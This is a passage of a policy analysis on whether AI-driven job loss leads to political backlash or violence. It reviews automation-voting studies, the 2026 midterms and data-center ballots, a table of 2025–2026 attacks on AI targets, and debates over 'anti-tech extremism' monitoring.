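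Voters at the 75th percentile of exposure to automation were 3.5 percentage points more likely to support the radical right than voters at the 25th, according to a study by three Bocconi University researchers. The difference is large relative to average support in the sample, which was about 5 percent, but it amounts to only about 35 more supporters per 1,000 voters. The link remained after the researchers accounted for hostility to immigrants, cultural traditionalism, fear of losing status, and globalization.

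Workers at risk from automation tend to want more redistribution, yet the left did not benefit. In the 2019 version, Anelli and colleagues found that left-wing parties gained nothing from exposure to automation and that mainstream ones may even have lost votes. They suggested that tight budgets had made promises of compensation less believable, and that automation had weakened the unions that once tied factory workers to the left. They also cited an experiment in which people who had to choose employees to lay off picked more immigrants when the reason was automation than when it was a general restructuring. Piero Stanig said in an interview, reproduced in Basic Income Today's *Exposure to automation boosts support for the radical right, study finds*, that the team was still collecting data to test the union explanation. He described automation as one of several processes behind the political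 change.

Frey, Thor Berger and Chinchih Chen found in *Political machinery* (2018) that Donald Trump did better in the 2016 US presidential election in local labor markets with more exposure to robots, even after allowing for trade and offshoring. They estimated that if that exposure had not increased in the years before the election, Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin would have voted for Hillary Clinton, making her president.

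That counterfactual doesn't show that robots had a large effect. Trump won the three states by a combined total of about 78,000 votes out of nearly 14 million, so even a small influence on the vote could have decided the result. The calculation also assumes that nothing else would have changed without robots, but some factories might have closed or moved abroad, which could have angered the same voters. Because the study compares places, it can't show that the people who lost work were the ones who switched to Trump.

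### Winners, and people who stop voting

Office technology seems to have had a different political effect from robots. In *Not so disruptive after all*, Aina Gallego, Thomas Kurer and Nikolas Schöll followed British workers as their industries adopted digital technology, and found that most benefited. Highly skilled workers became more likely to vote and to support the Conservatives and the governing party. A new technology can therefore strengthen support for the existing order if enough people gain from it. The political effect of AI may depend on whether it keeps helping experienced professionals or starts to replace them too.

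Some people who lose out from automation withdraw from politics altogether. *Automation, Culture, and Vote Choice* (González-Rostani, 2022) uses survey data from 13 European countries to link exposure to automation with both political disengagement and support for the radical right. González-Rostani argues that the threat of losing work makes people more nostalgic and more hostile to immigrants, and that these feelings lead some of them to support the radical right and others to stop voting. Her method can separate these steps only if no unmeasured factor, such as upbringing, affects both the feelings and the political behavior. Similarly, in their work on robots, Anelli and colleagues found that exposed people felt less able to influence politics.

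Political withdrawal complicates the claim that job loss leads to instability. People who have given up on politics may be less likely to organize a protest, let alone an uprising. But they have also stopped using the lawful outlet that the Luddites lacked, and some might eventually look for another outlet. González-Rostani's evidence concerns votes and attitudes, so it doesn't show people doing so.

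### How people react to the threat from AI

Fear of losing work to machines long predates ChatGPT. In a 2017 European survey that González-Rostani cites, about 72 percent of respondents agreed that robots and AI steal people's jobs, and 44 percent thought a machine could do at least part of their own. Such fears are probably not enough to cause unrest, since Europe has not seen riots over automation.

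Jacobs designed a more detailed survey about AI, for which the polling organization More in Common questioned 8,234 working-age adults in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India in June and July 2026. Jacobs works at Oxford and at Google DeepMind, which supported the survey. He sorted workers by what they valued most about their jobs. About a third put purpose, learning or contributing to society first; 26 percent put pay and benefits first, 23 percent the company of others, and 17 percent status.

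Workers who cared most about pay were the most pessimistic about AI's political effects and most wanted to dismantle existing political institutions. Among people who expected AI to damage jobs in their own industry, however, pessimism about politics and the belief that the system is "rigged" rose most steeply among workers who valued their jobs for reasons other than money. This is a correlation, and Jacobs warns that a similar one in his data may arise simply because pessimistic people also expect the worst from AI. Telling a pollster that institutions should be dismantled is also very different from trying to dismantle them.

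Jacobs also asked how much guaranteed income people would need to leave their jobs. One in five would refuse even 120 percent of their salary, which suggests that a basic income would not satisfy everyone. But most people would leave for their full salary or less, and the differences between groups are small. Among those who accepted an offer, workers motivated by purpose wanted about 78 percent of their pay on average, and workers motivated by money wanted about 76 percent. These answers may understate how much a layoff would hurt, because Jacobs asked about leaving by choice.

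### The 2026 midterms

The American midterm elections of November 2026 were an early test of whether such worries change votes. Democrats won a sweeping victory. Hashim (2026) concluded in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, an analysis for the newsletter Transformer, that AI did not seem to have decided votes except in certain local races and ballot measures. Chow (2026) gave AI a larger role in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, published in Time magazine, and reported that anger over data centers had helped Democrats win.

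Polls seem to conflict on how much AI mattered to voters in the 2026 midterms. Mills (2026), in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*, quoted Brent Buchanan, who runs the Republican polling firm Cygnal, as saying that AI came last among the issues that drove votes, at 1 percent. Yet CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) described exit polls in which data centers were a major factor for more than half of voters. The results probably differ because the pollsters asked different questions. If voters can name only one main reason, an issue that ranks second or third gets a low score, but if they rate each issue separately, many issues can score highly. *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) cites a poll of the second kind, in which 56 percent of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major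 factor, but more cited government corruption and the cost of living.

Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) reported that, in an early count, 13 of the 15 House Republicans who lost had records in favor of rapid AI adoption. This would suggest a backlash if few of the Republicans who kept their seats had similar records, but the article doesn't give that figure. Republicans did badly overall and were friendlier to data centers than Democrats were, so the pattern could have appeared even if AI didn't affect how people voted.

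Local ballots gave a clearer result. The side opposing data center development won 40 of 41 contests, and Mills reports that Democratic and Republican areas voted similarly. Voters who objected were mostly concerned about electricity bills, water and the environment. Jobs came up less directly, as when people in focus groups complained about buildings where "nobody actually works". Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns, met young union members in Michigan who were afraid of taking on debt to learn skills that AI would make worthless. His account is useful evidence of how some workers feel, but it can't show how many voted because of that fear.

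Job loss may matter more at the next election. In *The Coming AI Backlash*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, Chris McGuire predicts that AI policy will be the most important issue in the 2028 presidential race, as disruption affects more voters personally. He acknowledges that AI did not appear in Gallup's latest tracking poll of the country's most important problems. His forecast depends on layoffs that the national employment data do not yet show.

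If McGuire is right, the result would be political backlash, which would not necessarily make the country less secure. An angry town that blocks a data center with a ballot measure has got what it wanted peacefully. Votes for the radical right are a harder case, because a party can win a fair election and then use its power to weaken courts or future elections. That would be a serious danger, but evidence of it would have to come from what the party did in office, not from a difference of 3.5 percentage points in its support. Election results also aren't evidence that displaced workers are turning to riots or violence.

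## Violence against AI and what security analysts make of it

Aid agencies and armies have long assumed that jobs prevent political violence, usually because a young man with a decent wage has more to lose by joining an insurgency than one with no work. If so, places with higher unemployment should suffer more attacks. Berman, Callen and colleagues (2009) tested that prediction in *Do Working Men Rebel?*, using data from Afghanistan, Iraq and the Philippines.

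They matched local surveys of unemployment to military records of attacks on government and allied forces. The Iraqi records alone covered almost 150,000 incidents. A district might have both few jobs and many attacks because of its history or ethnic makeup, so they compared each area with itself over time and allowed for nationwide changes. In all three countries, attacks were less frequent when unemployment was higher. The Afghan result is weak by itself, but the three together make it very unlikely that unemployment and attacks on government forces rose together. Insurgent attacks that killed civilians had no significant relationship with unemployment.

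Berman and his co-authors thought two explanations fitted best. One is that an army's money buys more tips about insurgents when people are poorer. The other is that checkpoints and blast walls make attacks harder but also hurt local business. They couldn't separate the two with their data, and neither implies that losing a job makes anyone more peaceful. They acknowledged that joblessness may still push some people toward violence, with stronger forces hiding the effect. They also cited research that points the other way, including findings that insurgent violence in rural Colombia fell when farm prices rose and that crime in the United States rises when legal wages fall.

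The lesson for rich democracies is that unemployment poorly predicted where violence would occur, even in countries with active insurgencies to join. There is no reason to expect higher unemployment to reduce violence in an American suburb, which has no blast walls and no army paying residents for tips.

### Graduates without matching jobs

The Arab Spring is a closer comparison for the young graduates whom AI seems to be affecting. In *Why was the Arab World Poised for Revolution?* (2012), Campante and Chor argued that the uprisings followed a rapid expansion of schooling without enough good jobs to match. Eight of the 20 countries with the largest gains in average schooling between 1980 and 2010 belonged to the Arab League, including Tunisia, Egypt and Libya. Qatar, Kuwait and the United Arab Emirates had low unemployment and no mass protests.

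Campante and Chor accept that people were angry, but their explanation depends mainly on how much pay people lose by protesting. Education provides skills that are useful both at work and in politics. If a graduate trained for a $200-a-day profession can find only $50-a-day work, a day at a demonstration costs them $50 in lost pay instead of $200. This drop in pay should hardly affect voting, because voting takes so little time.

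Survey data from 40 countries fit this account. People with at least some secondary education were more willing to attend lawful demonstrations where schooling had grown quickly, but only if unemployment was also high. There was no such clear pattern for voting. Between 1990 and 2009, rising schooling combined with high unemployment also made a change of national leader more likely.

Campante and Chor cautioned that they had not established cause and effect, and their theory can't predict when an uprising will come. They wrote that instability in Kazakhstan would not shock them, and deadly unrest did break out there in January 2022, although a rise in fuel prices set it off. They also thought China might become less stable if it could not create enough jobs for its graduates, but China has had no comparable uprising.

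Campante and Chor's most useful finding for rich democracies is that 19 countries outside the Middle East also combined large gains in schooling with high unemployment, yet stayed calm. Most were democracies, and 13 of the 19 changed their leader between 2005 and 2009. Only two of the eight Middle Eastern countries in the same position did, and one of those was Iraq. Campante and Chor suggest that elections may have eased discontent elsewhere. If they are right, underemployed graduates in a democracy will probably protest more and help to remove governments. This political backlash gives little reason to expect a revolution.

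### The record of attacks in 2025 and 2026

Attacks connected to AI are still few enough to examine one by one. The table covers attacks on AI companies, their executives, officials who supported data centers, and infrastructure that serves them. It draws on *War Against Technology* (Lubrano, 2026), which reviews recent incidents in Europe and North America, and *Beyond Misuse* (Veilleux-Lepage, 2026), published in the counterterrorism journal *CTC Sentinel*. Legal statuses are as reported in spring 2026 and may have changed.

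| Date | Target | Harm | Legal status | Documented motive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Construction site of an AI data center in Meudon, France | Arson damage | Anarchist cell claimed responsibility | Surveillance and military uses of AI |
| January 2026 | Power cables in Berlin | 45,000 homes and 2,000 businesses lost power | Anarchist network claimed responsibility | Fossil fuels and data centers' energy use |
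| April 6, 2026 | Home of Indianapolis councilor Ron Gibson | 13 shots hit the house | No suspect named | Note reading "No Data Centers", with no reason given |
| April 10, 2026 | Home of OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman, then the company's headquarters | Firebomb thrown at the home | Suspect facing federal charges, unproven | Fear that AI will cause human extinction |
| About April 12, 2026 | Altman's home | Shot allegedly fired toward the property | Two arrests | None documented |

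No one cited jobs as a motive in any of the five cases. One case concerns energy and the environment, another surveillance and war, and a third extinction. In the fourth, in Indianapolis, residents had been protesting the data center's effects on the environment and the neighborhood, but the note doesn't show whether the shooter shared their concerns. The fifth case has no known motive.

The count stays the same if attacks on other kinds of target are included. The Justice Department said opposition to data centers was one of several motives for a foiled plot against a martial arts event at the White House in June, The National reported. Two self-described ecofascists who attacked a San Diego mosque cited "AI slop" (low-quality machine-made content), according to AlterNet's *Americans are fighting rapid technological change*, but neither that article nor The National's mentions job loss.

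The case closest to a worker's revolt did not involve AI. In April 2026, a fire at a warehouse in Ontario, California, caused an estimated $500 million in damage. Federal prosecutors allege that a worker there set it and complained about low pay. Veilleux-Lepage includes the case because warehouse jobs are easy to automate and another worker might blame AI for the same frustrations. That concern is reasonable but so far hypothetical. The fire shows that one person with an economic grievance can do damage on this scale without a mass movement.

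There are two reasons not to read too much into the absence of job loss as a motive in these attacks. First, Lubrano points out that no comprehensive database of anti-technology violence exists, and that existing databases often classify such attacks under broader labels such as "anarchist". Second, displaced workers may attack other targets. HSToday's *When AI Disruption Meets Radicalization* argues that many will blame the government, immigrants or political opponents instead of AI. That fits the European evidence that automation helps the radical right, and a list of attacks on AI targets could therefore miss violence that job loss helped cause. But attributing such an attack to AI would require showing that the attacker had lost work to it, or expected to.

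These attacks also fall well short of endangering a state. The most disruptive, the Berlin outage, affected one city for a limited time. The shooting in Indianapolis may matter beyond its physical damage, because the victim was an elected official who had just supported a local project. If councilors begin to vote out of fear of being shot, local government works less well.

### What analysts think could happen next

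Yannick Veilleux-Lepage, of the Royal Military College of Canada, has made the most developed argument that AI is creating conditions for political violence. He examines how AI changes the lives of people who might become violent, whereas most earlier research on AI and terrorism focused on how terrorists might use the technology. Job loss is only one of the grievances he identifies. The others include state surveillance, weak regulation, environmental damage from data centers, and personal harm such as suicides after long conversations with chatbots.

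Veilleux-Lepage's main idea is an "accountability gap". He argues that when nobody is clearly responsible for a harm, anger shifts to whoever is visible, such as a famous chief executive or the councilor who approved a data center. If an insurance clerk loses her job to an automated system, for example, its designers have never heard of her, her manager was following a budget, and no executive singled her out. The speed of change makes the problem worse because new benefits, retraining programs and labor laws take years to arrive, so people may conclude that they have no lawful way to get help.

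This plausibly explains why someone might attack an executive they have never met. Veilleux-Lepage uses it to explain what makes AI different from earlier technologies, which is less convincing, because a steelworker who lost a job to cheaper imports couldn't easily name the person responsible either.

Veilleux-Lepage also raises a more serious difficulty with his theory. Hundreds of millions of people have the frustrations he describes, but when he wrote, fewer than a handful had allegedly acted on them. He answers that grievance is necessary for this kind of violence but not sufficient. That protects the theory but makes it much less useful for prediction. Police can't identify who is dangerous from a condition that hundreds of millions of people meet, and a government can't use it to estimate how much more violence to expect if unemployment doubles. Veilleux-Lepage calls his framework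 theoretical and does not claim to predict how often attacks will happen.

The Soufan Center's *As Data Centers Proliferate, Anti-AI Resistance Has the Potential to Turn Violent* (2025) argued that AI's perceived impact on employment might matter more than its actual impact. The center, a security research organization, based its concern partly on online discussions of data centers, where calls to destroy the buildings before they destroyed people's livelihoods were among the most common themes. Job loss therefore appears in the threats, though not among the recorded motives for attacks.

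If perception is what matters, an unemployment rate of 4 percent is less reassuring than it seems. But fears of losing jobs to AI are common and rarely lead to violence. The center cited a Gallup finding that 61 percent of Americans believe AI will destroy more jobs than it creates. Posting a threat is also much easier than carrying it out. The center's later survey, *Violent Threats and Data Center Resistance Accelerate* (2026), described fear of automation as one of several themes, along with electricity rates, the concentration of wealth and officials who seemed indifferent.

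Russell Lundberg, a security scholar at Sam Houston State University who previously worked at RAND, thinks whether displaced workers turn to violence depends heavily on whether they have an organization to represent them. In HSToday's *Violence Against AI Has Started, and It is Following a Familiar Pattern*, he points to New York's taxi and rideshare drivers, who faced competition from driverless cars. They had a union with 28,000 members, and they pressed their case without attacking anything until the state withdrew a robotaxi proposal and the city let a testing permit lapse.

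Graduates who can't find entry-level work have almost no equivalent organization. Lundberg thinks this keeps them quiet for now, but leaves them open to recruitment by a movement that tells them the system will never help. He compares this with the late nineteenth century, when scattered anger over industrialization fed anarchist and communist movements over several decades. Something similar is a real possibility, but most workers who lost out to industrialization joined neither movement. Lundberg also gives too little weight to American graduates' ability to vote.

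Lundberg distinguishes anger over jobs from fear of extinction. Someone who has lost wages wants a remedy that an employer or government could provide, so the anger has what he calls a "natural ceiling". Someone who believes that AI will kill everyone may feel that almost any act is justified. This would help explain why the suspect in the Altman case wrote about extinction and had no known personal stake. It also suggests that job loss is more likely to lead to strikes, protests and isolated attacks than to a long terrorist campaign. However, Lundberg offers only a few historical examples for this, and a displaced worker could also come to fear extinction.

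Mainstream policy institutes have also begun to consider whether AI could become a terrorist cause in its own right. McCabe (2026) examined the question for the Center for Strategic and International Studies in October. *Will AI Concerns Become a New Source of Terrorism?* considers the attacks so far alongside how earlier terrorist causes emerged.

The more skeptical analysts dispute only parts of the argument that job loss leads to insecurity. The Counter Extremism Project's *Anti-Tech Extremism and the Data Center Challenge* addresses the present scale of the danger. It emphasizes that the two April attacks do not establish a unified movement and that threats made up a small fraction of the online discussion the Soufan Center examined. Lubrano addresses severity, adding that anarchist attacks in Europe seldom cause casualties and are far less deadly than jihadist or far-right terrorism.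 Neither claims that a large rise in unemployment would be harmless. Berman and his co-authors come closest to challenging the link between job loss and insecurity, but their evidence is from war zones.

### Official warnings about "anti-tech extremism"

American law enforcement agencies have started to treat hostility to AI as a security matter. In May 2026, Wired's *US Law Enforcement Warns of 'Anti-Tech Extremism' as AI Hatred Grows* described more than 1,000 pages of unpublished reports from the Department of Homeland Security, the FBI and fusion centers, where federal, state and local agencies share intelligence. According to Wired, this work followed a presidential memorandum that told the Justice Department to target people with anti-American views.

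One document comes close to stating the whole third link. New York's Intelligence and Counterterrorism Bureau warned that the "chaotic atmosphere" created by AI over the next five years could fuel large protests that "devolve into civil unrest" and extremist violence, especially in big cities. Like RAND in its 2017 warning, the bureau gives no probability. In the passage Wired quotes, it blames AI in general and does not mention jobs, so the passage is not evidence that officials expect unemployment in particular to cause riots.

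Officials do have reasons to pay attention. Within one week in April, attackers targeted the homes of a prominent executive and an elected councilor, and the Soufan Center had found that online threats against local officials were increasing. Police have a duty to respond when a councilor is threatened before a vote on a data center.

The new category might include too many people. The FBI and the Department of Homeland Security do not use the term "anti-tech violent extremism" in their public guides to domestic extremism, so outsiders can't easily tell what it covers. AI Directory's *Leaked reports US agencies tracking anti tech extremism* says that one report listed photography as a sign of suspicious activity. Agencies also monitored local budget and school board meetings where residents had criticized data centers. By the end of 2025, hundreds of local groups opposed to data centers were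 active in 42 states, and in November 2026 their side won nearly every ballot contest on the subject. Monitoring these groups' meetings would put a large, successful and lawful movement under suspicion to find a few violent people.

Lubrano and Veilleux-Lepage both object to this kind of securitization on civil liberties grounds, and because they think it could produce the violence it is supposed to prevent. Anti-technology extremists already claim that governments and technology companies are building a surveillance state. Lubrano argues that treating peaceful critics as potential terrorists would seem to confirm that claim. Veilleux-Lepage adds that people are more likely to turn to violence when they believe lawful channels have closed. Residents who complain at a school board meeting, for example, are using a lawful channel, and may stop if the police are monitoring them.

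Campaigners for AI safety could face the same treatment. The suspect in the Altman attack had joined a group that wants to pause AI development and posted regularly on its online forum. The group distanced itself from the violence. Investigators would want to read the suspect's posts, but that would not justify watching everyone else who favors a pause.

The best evidence for the objection comes from the movement against nuclear power. Veilleux-Lepage cites comparative research by the political scientist Dieter Rucht, which found that governments avoided the worst escalation when they talked to opponents early and made concessions. At Creys-Malville in France in 1977, police killed one protester and wounded more than 100 others, and parts of a peaceful movement then turned to sabotage. This evidence supports the objection but does not prove it, because governments may also have used more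 force where protesters were already more radical.

The Counter Extremism Project suggests a narrower approach. Analysts would look for a specific target, the ability to attack it and movement toward action, and would not treat opposition to AI as a warning sign by itself. They would still find it difficult to judge when an angry post becomes a plan, but this approach would exclude nearly everyone who speaks at a public meeting.

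Governments can also address the complaints directly. After New York State announced a temporary halt to data center construction, Veilleux-Lepage defended it at an event covered by The National. He said that studying the effects on water and the environment during the pause would help narrow the accountability gap, and he rejected the idea that such regulation rewards extremists. His argument is reasonable for complaints about water and electricity. A pause would do much less for a graduate who can't find work, because companies can use existing data centers to run the AI that replaces entry-level staff.
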